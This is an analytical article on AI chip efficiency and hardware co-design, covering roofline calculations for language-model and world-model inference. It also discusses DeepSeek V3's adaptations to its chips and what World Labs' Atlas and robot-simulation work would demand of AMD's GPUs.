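Li's remark that AI is "hobbled in efficiency" without a hardware effort is correct if it means that models need chips and software that suit them. A poor match can leave more than 99% of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. But an AI lab does not have to belong to a chipmaker to be efficient. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made large gains on chips it bought from Nvidia, and OpenAI has influenced AMD's designs as a customer.

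### Output per second, per joule and per dollar

Developers can measure a language model's efficiency in tokens per second, per joule of energy or per dollar. Someone waiting for an answer notices tokens per second. Tokens per joule matter for a robot running on a battery, or a data centre that cannot get more electricity. A company with millions of users tracks tokens per dollar, which depends on the price of the chips and the power they use.

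Improving one measure does not improve the others equally. According to Jon Peddie Research, AMD claims that its newest GPU, the Instinct MI455X, can produce up to 34 times as many tokens as the earlier MI355X, at up to 18 times lower cost per token. If both figures come from the same comparison, the newer hardware costs nearly twice as much per hour to run.

### Why chips rarely reach their peak speed

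A chip's peak speed is the number of arithmetic operations it could do each second if the data always arrived in time. In practice the data often arrives late, because a GPU keeps a model's parameters in memory next to the processor and can do arithmetic much faster than it can read them.

Engineers use the roofline model, which Samuel Williams and colleagues published in 2009, to work out which limit applies:

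attainable speed = the lesser of peak compute and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it reads. The roofline model is named for the shape of its graph, in which attainable speed rises with operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat.

*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) uses the example of a CPU that can do 1 trillion operations a second and read 50 gigabytes a second. To keep that processor busy, a program has to do 20 operations on each byte it reads. A program that does only five will run at a quarter of the peak speed. Adding arithmetic circuits would not help it, but doubling the memory bandwidth would double its speed.

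Language models work in two stages that fall on opposite sides of this limit. A model can process all the tokens in a prompt together, so the chip reads each parameter once and uses it many times. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and the chip has to read the parameters again for each one. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts this second stage at roughly one or two operations per byte. Nvidia's H800, the GPU that DeepSeek used, needs about 295 operations per byte to reach its peak, according to *GQLA* (2026).

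Training is more like reading a prompt, because developers feed in many examples at once. So memory bandwidth is mainly a problem for inference, though the links between chips are a bottleneck for training.

### A model with 70 billion parameters

A language model with 70 billion parameters, each stored as an 8-bit (one-byte) number, occupies 70 GB. AMD's MI355X can read 8 terabytes (8,000 GB) a second, according to Wccftech. If the chip serves one user and has to read the whole model for each token, it can produce at most 8,000 ÷ 70, or about 114 tokens a second.

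Each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so generating 114 tokens a second takes about 16 trillion operations a second. Wccftech's peak figure for a system of eight MI355X chips works out to about 10,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second per chip, so the model uses roughly 0.16% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. Peak figures often include a speedup from skipping zeros, but even if the true peak were half as high, more than 99% of that capacity would be idle.

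Storing the parameters as 4-bit numbers shrinks the model to 35 GB and doubles the limit to about 229 tokens a second. It also reduces accuracy, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Some models still work well after such coarse rounding, but others give worse answers.

Batching, or serving several users at once, makes better use of the chip because it reads each parameter once and applies it to a token for every user. With 32 users, the chip could produce up to 3,657 tokens a second in total and use about 5% of its arithmetic capacity, while each user would still get 114 tokens a second.

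Long conversations reduce that gain. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. Users cannot share a cache because their conversations differ. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen-2.5 72B, an Alibaba model of about the size in this example, needs 328 kilobytes (KB) of cache per token. If each of the 32 users has a conversation of 10,000 tokens, the caches total 105 GB. The chip then has to read 175 GB for every round of tokens, and each user gets no more than 46 tokens a second.

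*PAPI* (2025) finds the same limit for a 30-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100. With more than 32 users, arithmetic became the bottleneck in the layers where users share parameters. Even with 128 users, memory remained the bottleneck in the attention layers, which read the caches.

The MI455X can read 23.3 terabytes a second, 2.9 times as much as the MI355X, according to ServeTheHome. Its limits for the same model are higher in proportion:

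| Maximum total tokens per second | MI355X | MI455X |
|---|---:|---:|
| One user, 8-bit parameters | 114 | 333 |
| One user, 4-bit parameters | 229 | 666 |
| 32 users, 8-bit parameters, ignoring caches | 3,657 | 10,651 |
| 32 users, 8-bit parameters, 10,000-token conversations | 1,464 | 4,264 |

Every figure rises by the same factor because memory bandwidth is the limit in each case. The new chip can do 20,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Digital Citizen's *AMD Instinct MI455X Brings 432GB of HBM4 and 40 PFLOPs*, so a single user would still use only about 0.23% of its arithmetic capacity. AMD increased bandwidth more than peak compute, which slightly reduces the imbalance between them. It also raised the memory from 288 GB to 432 GB, enough to hold about 110 of those long conversations instead of 66.

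Batching has an even larger effect on energy and cost. The MI355X draws up to 1,400 watts. At full power, each token would take about 12 joules with one user, compared with about 1 joule when 32 users with long conversations share the chip. If the chip rented for $3 an hour, the cost of a million tokens would fall from about $7.30 to $0.57. But each user would wait more than twice as long for an answer, so a robot that has to react immediately may not be able to share a chip this way.

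All these figures are upper limits, and real software runs below them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measures the shortfall when a model serves one user by dividing the time needed to read the data at full bandwidth by the median time of 30 measured steps. A result of 0.5 would mean each token took twice as long as reading the data required, so engineers could speed up the model without a new chip.

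AMD claims up to a 34-fold gain for the MI455X, but bandwidth accounts for only a 2.9-fold gain. The rest has to come from other changes, such as lower-precision numbers, larger batches, faster links between chips and better software.

### What DeepSeek gained from co-design

DeepSeek's work on its V3 model is one of the best-documented cases of co-design. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek could not change the chip, so it designed the model to suit it. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek describe four main changes.

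They compressed the key-value cache to about 70 KB per token, compared with 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. With a cache that small, the 70-billion-parameter model above could generate up to 86 tokens a second for each of its 32 users on the MI355X, instead of 46.

They also divided much of the model into "experts", groups of parameters that handle different tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. Most of that reduction in computation would appear on any chip, but one detail was specific to DeepSeek's hardware. Links within each server were about four times as fast as links between servers, so the designers limited each token to experts on no more than four servers.

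DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. In trials on two earlier models, accuracy fell by less than 0.25%. Nvidia had supported 8-bit training for some time, but according to Zhao and colleagues, no large open-source model had used it before V3. A hardware improvement can therefore go unused until model developers learn to take advantage of it.

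Finally, V3 predicts an extra token at each step and then checks it, much as AMD's small AMD-135M model predicts tokens for a larger model to check. Between 80% and 90% of the extra tokens were correct, and V3 generated text 1.8 times as fast.

The 8-bit trials and the test of extra tokens are stronger evidence than the comparisons with Llama, because each of the first two compares a model with and without one change, while Llama differs from V3 in many ways. DeepSeek measured its own work. Multiplying the gains together would not give the total improvement, because several of them relieve the same bottleneck.

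DeepSeek could not fix some problems by changing the model. Its researchers invented a number format more accurate than the standard 8-bit ones, but abandoned it because converting numbers on the H800 could add 50% to 100% to the time spent sending data. During training, up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units had to manage communication instead of doing the model's calculations.

The network also limited V3's speed. Zhao and colleagues calculated a maximum of 67 tokens a second for each user with the links DeepSeek had, and about 1,200 with those in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 tightly connected GPUs. They did not test the second figure, which assumes nothing else slows the system down, but the increase is far larger than the 1.8-fold gain from predicting extra tokens.

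These limits support Li's argument well. Even after thoroughly adapting their model, DeepSeek's engineers asked chipmakers for more precise 8-bit arithmetic, circuits to convert number formats and separate processors to handle network traffic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already had built-in support for one of the techniques they wanted, which Nvidia had added without owning DeepSeek.

A model tuned closely to one chip can be less efficient on another. *GQLA* compares the H800 with Nvidia's H20-3e, another export-restricted chip, which has more memory bandwidth but only about a seventh of the computing power. The H20-3e needs about 31 operations per byte to reach its peak, compared with 295 for the H800. A model tuned to the H800 may do too much arithmetic for the H20-3e and leave some of the chip's bandwidth unused.

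### Taalas and the limits of specialisation

In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas, a Toronto company that builds each chip around a single model. The companies did not announce a price, according to Verdict. Taalas's demonstration chip, the HC1, has the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, built into its circuits. Because the HC1 doesn't have to fetch those parameters from separate memory for each token, as a GPU does, it avoids most of the memory bandwidth limit.

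Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens a second for one user. A GPU using 4-bit parameters and generating one token at a time would have to read 4 GB of parameters 17,000 times a second to match that. This is 68 terabytes a second, nearly three times the MI455X's memory bandwidth.

The HC1 is about ten times as fast as the chip from Cerebras, which also specializes in fast inference, uses a tenth of the power and costs a twentieth as much to build, according to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026). Cerebras had already shown the value of keeping parameters close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Its enormous chip has 44 GB of onboard memory and ran Llama 3.1 8B at 1,800 tokens a second in August 2024 (Willison, 2024).

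Taalas ran the tests on its own chip and on Nvidia's, and took the figures for its other competitors from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The comparison may also make the HC1 look better than it is because the chip stores parameters as 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, according to beAroundHere in *Taalas Develops ASIC Chip Running Llama 3.1 at 17,000 Tokens Per Second*. Such low precision can make a model faster but its answers worse.

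Size is another obstacle. The HC1 covers 815 square millimetres, close to the largest chip that factories can normally print in one piece, and holds only 8 billion parameters. At the same density, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about nine chips. Newer manufacturing methods could reduce that number, but the largest models would still need many chips.

The owner of an HC1 can adjust the model by adding a small set of extra parameters, but cannot replace it. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and better small models were available by the time Taalas announced the chip in February 2026. A hardwired chip makes the most sense for a company that expects to serve one unchanged model to a very large number of users for a long time.

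In its announcement, AMD said it would combine Taalas's technology with Instinct GPUs in larger systems. It does not plan to replace its GPUs with such chips. AMD has a similar arrangement with Cerebras, through a partnership rather than a purchase. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, that deal will use different hardware to read prompts and write answers. The split follows from the roofline model, since reading a prompt needs arithmetic and writing an answer needs bandwidth.

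### How much progress comes from algorithms?

The best argument against Li is that models have become more efficient mainly through better algorithms and training, not better chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025.

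To find out why, they looked only at open-weight models. Any company can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of computing. They then removed the part of the decline that came from cheaper hardware. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms.

Hardware has improved more slowly than algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year, while better algorithms cut the operations needed for the same performance to about a third each year. If both rates lasted three years, hardware would make AI about 2.2 times as efficient, and algorithms would make it about 27 times as efficient. Developers can also use a better algorithm in their next training run without waiting years for a new chip.

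Those rates are a particular problem for Taalas. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a chip that cannot run new models loses a tenfold advantage in about two years, because GPUs can run the better models as soon as they come out.

But "algorithms" is a broad category in these estimates. Gundlach and colleagues include everything that reduces the operations needed for a task, such as better training data and dividing models into experts. DeepSeek chose some of its methods to suit the H800, yet much of their benefit would count as algorithmic under this definition. The price of an operation is also a poor measure of memory bandwidth, which limits many models when they generate answers. The estimates are good evidence that most recent gains did not require a new chip, but they don't show that developers could have made those gains without paying attention to the chips they had.

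Algorithms may also depend on hardware in a more basic way. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much more computing the models then needed. The improvements they tested together accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

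Most of the explained gain came from two changes whose benefits grew with the amount of computing. One was the move from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together, these changes made up 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The transformer was also a much better match for GPUs. An LSTM has to go through a text one token at a time even in training, while a transformer can process all the tokens at once. The researchers counted operations, so their figures leave out this advantage. Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate far to reach the scale of models in actual use. If they are right, though, someone with little computing power would have gained far less from the same discoveries. That supports the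 less-quoted part of Li's sentence, that AI was hobbled in scale too.

The price study gives another reason to expect demand for better hardware. The cost of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of three to 18 each year, even as the cost of any fixed level of ability fell. Developers put much of the savings into larger models and longer reasoning.

### Co-design by contract

OpenAI and Anthropic both work closely with AMD's engineers, though neither is part of AMD. OpenAI has done so for longer and is more deeply involved in the hardware. In June 2025, Su called OpenAI a very early design partner for the MI450 series, which includes the MI455X, according to CRN Asia's *AMD calls OpenAI ‘early design partner’ for MI450*.

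That October, OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several chip generations, and the companies agreed to share technical expertise to improve their product roadmaps. AMD (2025) gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as it bought more chips and the companies met other targets. That is more than ten times as many shares as AMD later issued to acquire World Labs, although OpenAI will get all of them only if it buys a very large number of chips.

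By July 2026, AMD had said that OpenAI's early information about its future models had helped shape the MI400 generation and was influencing the MI500. OpenAI also used AMD's new Helios system, which combines GPUs, CPUs and networking in one large cabinet, for several months before installing it in data centres. Engineers from both companies looked for faults together and worked on compilers for AMD's chips. AMD has not said which features of the MI400 exist because of OpenAI, so outsiders cannot measure OpenAI's influence.

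AMD's agreement with Anthropic is mainly to supply GPUs, but it also covers software engineering. In July 2026 the companies began a multi-year project using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to adapt programs to Instinct GPUs and speed up work on ROCm. AMD also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. The agreement is good evidence that a lab can get a chipmaker's engineering help by contract, but it does not include a commitment by Anthropic to help design chips.

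In November, OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits in AMD's GPUs. The models rewrote the code that describes important blocks of a flagship GPU, then used design software from Synopsys to check that the new circuits still did the same job. The best result was a 14% improvement in chip designers' combined measure of power use, speed and area, on designs that AMD's engineers had already optimised heavily. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI said the work took less than five months, when it would normally take about a year.

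AMD put some of the changes into a chip design it had recently sent for manufacture and saved others for later versions. The 14% in the headline *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) applies only to the best of the blocks that OpenAI's models worked on, though the headline could suggest that the whole GPU improved by that much. If a block covers a tenth of a chip, making it 14% smaller reduces the chip's total area by only 1.4%. For AMD's next flagship CPU, the gains in individual blocks were below 10%.

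OpenAI's work with AMD weakens the best argument for ownership, which is that only people inside a chipmaker can see confidential designs early enough to change them. AMD let OpenAI's models rewrite the circuits of AMD's most important product. OpenAI was a customer, but it has also designed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, which could reduce its need for AMD's chips.

### Does a lab have to join a chipmaker?

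A lab can get hardware that suits its models without joining a chipmaker, but this is much easier for a large company. OpenAI could offer AMD an order of 6 gigawatts and could also afford to develop Jalapeño. AMD had much less commercial reason to change a future chip for World Labs, with its staff of about 70, than for OpenAI. Joining AMD may give World Labs influence that it could not have bought as a customer.

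More companies can take DeepSeek's approach, since it requires skilled engineers but no special relationship with a chipmaker. The abandoned number format shows its limits. A small lab can adapt its model to the chips on sale, publish the changes it would like, and hope that larger customers want them too.

Ownership does not guarantee good access to hardware either. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that AMD's own engineers complained most about a persistent lack of stable groups of GPUs for developing software. Li's researchers could face the same shortage.

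Losing the freedom to choose its chips may also put World Labs at a technical disadvantage. Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said when the company announced its agreement with AMD that using several kinds of hardware let it match each workload to the right one. The roofline calculation supports this policy, since a chip that is good for processing prompts may be a poor choice for generating answers.

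Nobody has compared similar labs inside and outside chipmakers, so it is unclear how much being owned by one helps. Ownership is most likely to help a small lab whose models need hardware features that AMD's largest customers have not already asked for. Those customers mainly run language models and already have good reason to demand more memory bandwidth, smaller number formats and faster links. The value to World Labs of joining AMD therefore depends on how much its models need other features.

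## What do World Labs' models demand of a chip?

World Labs' models need far more arithmetic per user than language models do, and they have to finish it on a strict schedule. A language model writing for one person leaves nearly all of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle, while a world model generating live high-resolution video for one person could use more than half of it. The world model also has to retain enough information about a place to show it again unchanged.

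AMD can learn what heavy arithmetic requires of a chip from any customer that generates images or video. The World Labs team knows more about how a model stores information about places, how to combine generated images with ordinary computer graphics, and how to simulate robots. AMD's largest AI customers mainly run language models, so they have less reason to ask for chips suited to this work.

### Marble builds a scene once

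Marble began as a limited test in September 2025, according to Contrary Research. It opened to everyone that November. The model works out the three-dimensional layout of what the user's pictures show, generates the rest and saves the scene as a file that the user can explore in a web browser. A room looks the same when the user returns because the file stores its shape.

The file is made of Gaussian splats, which are partly transparent blobs, each with a position, size, orientation and colour. They are called Gaussian because each one fades from its centre along a bell-shaped curve. To draw a view, a program works out where each splat appears on the screen, sorts the splats by distance and blends their colours. With enough splats, the result can look like a photograph.

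In the standard format, which European researchers introduced in 2023, each splat takes 59 numbers: three for its position, three for its size, four for its orientation, one for its opacity and 48 for how its colour changes with the viewing angle. These colour changes let a polished table look shiny from only one side. At four bytes per number, a scene of 2 million splats occupies about 472 megabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold and draw.

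Marble therefore needs a powerful GPU while it makes the scene, but very little computing power afterwards. World Labs has further reduced the load on the user's device with Spark 2.0, which sends splats over the internet at different levels of detail, according to World Labs' *Research & Insights*. Drawing splats is mostly sorting and blending, so it makes little use of the matrix-multiplication circuits that take up much of an AI chip.

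### RTFM generates each view as the user moves

In October 2025, World Labs released a research preview of a different kind of system, the Real-Time Frame Model (RTFM). RTFM takes one or more pictures of a place and a camera position, and generates what the camera would see from there without building a file of shapes. When the user moves, it generates another picture. It learned from video how shadows and reflections behave, which graphics programmers normally have to describe with rules.

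RTFM doesn't store the shape of a place, so its only record is its pictures. If it had to process all of them for every new frame, each frame would take more computation than the one before. World Labs solved this by giving every picture a pose, meaning the position and direction of the camera. When the user walks into a kitchen, RTFM retrieves only pictures taken in or near the kitchen. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) calls this "context juggling". This method let the model run at interactive speed on one Nvidia H100, however long the user stayed.

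RTFM's scenes were static. World Labs designed the model mainly to fill in views between pictures it already had, and it was less suited to creating a place from scratch.

### Atlas predicts the next view

Atlas, which World Labs announced in September 2026, is a much larger model that can do both. Li has likened it to a language model that predicts the next view instead of the next word. It works in roughly this order:

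1. The user supplies text, pictures or video, with a camera position for each picture if one is known.
2. Atlas converts this material into a context, the equivalent of a language model's prompt, in which each picture has a place in three-dimensional space.
3. The user chooses a new camera position.
4. Atlas starts with random noise and removes some of it in each of several passes, until a picture emerges that fits the context. This technique is called diffusion.
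5. Atlas adds the finished picture to the context and moves on to the next one.

Atlas can also estimate depth, the distance from the camera to each point in a picture. It can combine depth maps from several views into a cloud of points and turn that into splats. Users can therefore keep generating views with Atlas, or have it make a scene once and then draw that scene with little computation, as with Marble.

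World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), a report released on 8 December, gives more technical details. The final model has 14 billion parameters and can use 128 views at 1280×720 resolution. Like a language model, it keeps a key-value cache, and it adds each finished frame to that cache.

### How well does Atlas work?

World Labs tested Atlas on camera control and on reconstructing real places. In the camera test, described in World Labs' September announcement, *Atlas* (2026), each model had to turn one picture into a video that followed one to three camera movements, such as a pan. Outside raters chose which of two videos followed the movements better. They preferred Atlas to MiniMax H3 in 75% of votes, to Google's Gemini Omni Flash in 81% and to Seedance 2.5 in 94%.

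The test favoured Atlas because Atlas received the exact camera path as numbers. The other models don't accept such input, so they received a description in words. The result shows that precise camera input helps someone who wants a particular shot, but not that Atlas makes better-looking video.

The reconstruction test is stronger because all the models received the same kind of input, a few pictures with known camera positions. They had to place every pixel in three-dimensional space. World Labs itself ran Atlas and five specialist models on seven standard collections of scenes. Atlas's average error was 2.5% of the true distance, compared with 2.9% for the best specialist. At four metres, that would put a point about 10 centimetres out of place instead of about 12.

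Atlas had the lowest error on five collections and tied with or barely beat the best specialist on KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. On the last, Tanks and Temples, one specialist did better, with an error of 4.0% to Atlas's 4.2%. Atlas's error ranged from 0.7% on one set of indoor scenes to 6% on KITTI. A robot with an error of a few centimetres could plan a route through a warehouse but might miss a cable it was trying to pick up.

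### What would an hour of live 4K video take?

When World Labs introduced RTFM, it estimated that an ordinary video model would have to generate more than 100,000 tokens a second, each representing a small piece of video, to produce interactive 4K video at 60 frames a second. To keep a place consistent for an hour or more, the model would have to take into account well over 100 million earlier tokens. World Labs called this neither feasible nor affordable on current equipment.

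A rough calculation shows which parts of a chip would limit performance. Suppose a model the size of Atlas, with 14 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, generates 100,000 tokens a second on AMD's MI455X and removes the noise from each frame in four passes, which is plausible for a model tuned for speed.

Each token takes about two operations per parameter in each pass:

2 × 14 billion × 100,000 × 4 = 11,200 trillion operations a second

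That is 56% of the chip's peak speed for 8-bit numbers. The chip also has to read all 14 GB of parameters four times per frame, or 240 times a second. This takes 3.4 terabytes a second, about 14% of its memory bandwidth.

The balance is the reverse of that for the 70-billion-parameter language model in the earlier example:

| One user on an MI455X | Language model writing text | World model making 4K video |
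|---|---:|---:|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 14 billion |
| Tokens per second | 333 | 100,000 |
| Memory bandwidth used to read parameters | 100% | 14% |
| Arithmetic capacity used | 0.23% | 56% |

The world model does so much more arithmetic because it generates all the tokens in a frame at once. At 60 frames a second, each frame contains about 1,700 tokens, and the chip can read each parameter once and apply it to all of them. A language model would need to serve about 1,700 users at once to reach the same ratio of arithmetic to reading, even before counting their caches.

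So AMD would help this world model more by adding arithmetic circuits than by adding memory bandwidth. But one chip could not serve even two users of the model at once, while many people can share a chip running a language model. The cost per user could remain high unless World Labs finds a way to generate fewer tokens or use fewer passes.

These figures leave out the hardest part, remembering the past hour. Many models of this size have 40 layers and represent each token with 5,120 numbers in each layer. Comparing one new token with one old token and using the result takes about four operations per number, or 820,000 operations across all the layers. If the model compares 100,000 new tokens a second with 100 million old ones, and makes four passes, one user would need more than 1,600 MI455X chips running at peak speed.

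The cache would also be too large. Without compression, this model would store about 410 kilobytes for each old token, or 41 terabytes in total, which would fill the memory of 95 MI455X chips. If the cache were compressed as tightly as DeepSeek's, to 70 kilobytes per token, it would still need 17 chips. By contrast, a splat file of a few hundred megabytes can preserve a motionless room for as long as the user likes.

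No foreseeable chip will close a gap of more than a thousandfold, so World Labs had to change the model. With context juggling, the model processes only a small number of nearby views, however many it has stored, which removes most of the computation. A system could keep most of the old views in the cheaper memory attached to its CPU and send them to the GPU as the user approaches each place. This would make the link between the two processors more important, along with software that predicts where the user will go next. AMD makes both CPUs and GPUs and could design for this.

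World Labs' researchers could tell AMD's designers how many views a model needs at once, how often those views change, and how late a view can arrive before image quality drops. Records of language-model use are a poor substitute because people read a conversation in order but can turn around at any moment when exploring a building.

### How much delay can a user accept?

At 60 frames a second, a model has less than 17 milliseconds to produce each frame. Most readers don't mind if a language model pauses for half a second, but someone steering a camera will notice a frame that is 50 milliseconds late. Frame times therefore need to be consistent as well as fast on average.

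The model also can't generate frames far in advance, because they depend on where the user turns. A service that makes ordinary video clips can process requests in large batches and deliver each clip when it is ready, but an interactive one has to start each frame after the user's latest movement.

Splitting a frame among several GPUs can shorten the wait, but the chips then have to exchange results many times within those few milliseconds. Fast links between chips are as important here as they were for DeepSeek's language model. For a world model, however, the links must deliver each small message with as little delay as possible, as well as carry as much data as possible.

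In November 2026 World Labs released Frameboy, a demonstration of what the company could do on existing hardware. It sends views from a faster version of Atlas to a web browser at up to 15 frames a second, or one every 67 milliseconds, which is a quarter of the frame rate in the 4K example. Sending data between the user and the data centre also adds a delay that no GPU can remove.

World Labs said in *Frameboy* (2026) that the system needed a powerful cloud server and was "not cheap compared to local rendering methods", though it expected better hardware and software to lower the cost. The company did not name the make of GPU, so *Frameboy* is evidence of what the model requires but not of how well AMD's chips run it.

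### Can one chip generate a scene and draw it?

Many uses of World Labs' models combine neural networks with older computer graphics techniques. A game might use Atlas to generate a town and splats to draw it, then add ordinary three-dimensional characters. A robot simulator has to draw the scene and calculate what happens when a gripper touches a box.

AMD's Instinct GPUs are not ideal for all of this work. In 2020 AMD separated its data-centre GPU designs from its gaming ones and removed most of the circuits that only draw graphics, which left more room for arithmetic. An Instinct GPU can still draw splats in software, but it will be slower than AMD's gaming GPUs at other kinds of drawing, such as ray tracing, for which the gaming GPUs have special circuits.

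World Labs could help AMD decide whether to put some of those circuits back, pair Instinct with a gaming GPU or leave drawing to the user's device. The best choice depends on how often a program has to switch between generating and drawing. Separate machines are enough if the program generates a scene once, but moving data between them may take too long if it generates and draws every frame.

Physical simulation adds another kind of work. Neural networks do huge numbers of identical multiplications and can often use 8-bit numbers. Calculating how a cable bends round a hook takes many small steps, some of which depend on which objects are touching, and usually needs more precise numbers. Chipmakers have been giving more space to low-precision arithmetic for language models, and a robotics team's simulations would run more slowly if that space came from 32-bit arithmetic.

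World Labs distinguishes between a place that looks right and one that behaves correctly. Its *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) calls models that produce images "renderers" and warns that their output cannot be trusted to train a robot. This explains why World Labs wanted to buy a robotics company even though it already had a strong image model, Atlas.

### Training robots in simulation

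SceniX, the start-up that World Labs bought in July, turns a real task into a simulation that robots can practise in. Its engineers record the robot, its sensors, the objects and people demonstrating the task. They reconstruct all this as an interactive scene, then send the same movements to the real robot and the simulated one. If a box slides or tips differently in the simulation, the simulation needs work.

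Once the two match, the software makes thousands of variations by changing the lighting, clutter, friction and object positions. A policy, the model that controls a robot's movements, learns in these variations by trial and error. Nobody has to put the objects back by hand after each attempt.

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes policies that learned entirely in simulation and then controlled real robots. The robots plugged in cables, moved test tubes and picked single pencils out of a pile, and each of five tasks ran for an hour without human help. These objects are hard for robots to handle, especially cables, which change shape when touched. But World Labs chose the tasks, and an hour is short compared with a factory shift.

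The company also checked whether simulation could predict which policies would work best on a real robot. The task was to pass a cube from one hand to the other, and the company tested each version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on a real robot. Half the trials put the cube in positions outside those used in the policy's final training. Versions that did better in simulation also did better in reality. This is good evidence for that one task, and a team could use simulation results to avoid testing weak versions on expensive robots.

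Work of this kind needs throughput, the total amount of work a data centre can do in a given time. If each trial lasted 30 seconds, running 2,000 one after another would take nearly 17 hours, but running 500 at a time could finish them in two minutes. A slight delay in any one trial would not matter.

However, producing the pictures for those trials could take a lot of computing. If each of the 500 simulated robots had two cameras recording 30 frames a second, the system would have to produce 30,000 frames a second to keep up with real time. Generating them all with Atlas would take the equivalent of 2,000 Frameboy sessions. Splats would need far less computing, so engineers might use Atlas to create a variety of places and splats to draw them during training.

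World Labs has already tried part of this approach. It used Atlas to reconstruct two large spaces from phone videos, with 24 frames from each. Atlas also generated the colour and depth images a robot's cameras would record as it moved through them. In an earlier project with the simulation company Lightwheel, World Labs exported Marble scenes as splats and loaded them into a simulator. The steps World Labs lists for that project depend on two Nvidia programs, Omniverse NuRec to convert the splats and Isaac Sim to run the robots. AMD will need alternatives to both if it wants customers to do the same work entirely on its hardware.

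### What does the robot itself need?

A robot's chip has almost the opposite requirements from those in the data centre that trained it. Only the robot uses the chip, so it cannot save energy by sharing it with other users. The robot also has to react quickly. Its hand, moving at one metre a second, travels 10 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so it could drop a cup while waiting for a distant server.

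Power is just as restrictive. AMD's MI355X alone would drain a 500-watt-hour battery in about 21 minutes, even with the robot's motors off. A robot therefore needs a smaller chip and usually a smaller model. The SceniX approach suits a smaller chip because the policy does not have to generate detailed pictures of the world. The computationally demanding world model can stay in the data centre and be used to train the policy. A robot that used a world model to predict the results of its next move would need much more computing power on board, but it is still unclear whether robots will work that way.

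AMD already sells chips for both settings. Deutscher (2026), in *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B*, points to the Ryzen AI Embedded X100 series, which combines a CPU, a GPU and AI circuits in a package that withstands high temperatures. Robot makers also use the reprogrammable chips that AMD gained with Xilinx. A team that trains policies on Instinct GPUs and runs them on these smaller chips could test, for example, whether a robot still grips a cable reliably after engineers round its policy's parameters to 4-bit numbers.

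### What do language models already teach AMD?

Atlas is a transformer, like most language models, and mainly computes large matrix multiplications. World Labs says Atlas can use many of the same methods as language models to serve users quickly, including key-value caching and separate machines for reading input and generating output. AMD's work on faster memory, smaller number formats and better links will therefore help both kinds of model.

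Language models also need heavy arithmetic during training and when they process a long prompt. In that respect, generating frames resembles processing such a prompt every few milliseconds.

Even where the hardware is the same, the team could tell AMD when a shortcut is acceptable. A language model that uses slightly less precise numbers may choose a different word that is just as good. In a world model, a similar error could make a wall shift between frames, and the mistake could carry over into later frames, which AMD's engineers would not discover with a language test.

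Training is also much like that of language models, since World Labs found that Atlas gained new abilities as it used more computing power. But a frame takes up more of a model's context than a word does, and Atlas's training method also adds computation. Atlas learns to clean up a noisy copy of each frame using clean copies of the earlier frames, so that training resembles actual use. This takes about twice as much arithmetic per training step as a simpler method that uses only noisy copies.

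### How fast do these models run on AMD's GPUs?

AMD and World Labs had Marble running on AMD's chips by CES in January 2026. AMD described the joint work in March and World Labs described it in September, but neither gave a figure for the speed-up.

AMD has published figures for Matrix3D, a similar system from other developers that generates a panorama and turns it into a three-dimensional scene a user can explore. AMD's engineers changed the software and at least halved the time to make one scene, from 972 seconds to 482 on a single MI300 GPU and from 2,887 seconds to 1,306 on the older MI250. The improved program ran 2.7 times as fast on the MI300 as on the MI250.

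Those results suggest that World Labs could gain a lot from AMD's software engineers before any new chip arrives. They also show that AMD could adapt world models without owning the company that made them. AMD has also adapted HunyuanWorld-Voyager, which generates matching colour and depth images along a camera path. Eight minutes per scene is acceptable for a program like Marble, which builds a place once, but it is little evidence of how AMD's chips would handle live video.

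The most useful comparison would run Frameboy on an MI455X and on a recent Nvidia GPU at the same picture quality. AMD would need to publish the cost per user and the delay of the slowest frames as well as the average speed.

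## How could her appointment change what AMD researches and builds?

Li's appointment will probably affect AMD's software first, perhaps within months, and could expand its robotics research soon afterwards. Changes to its AI chips will take much longer. Her team might get a small change into a chip that goes on sale in 2028, but a design built around the team's findings is unlikely before 2029 or 2030.

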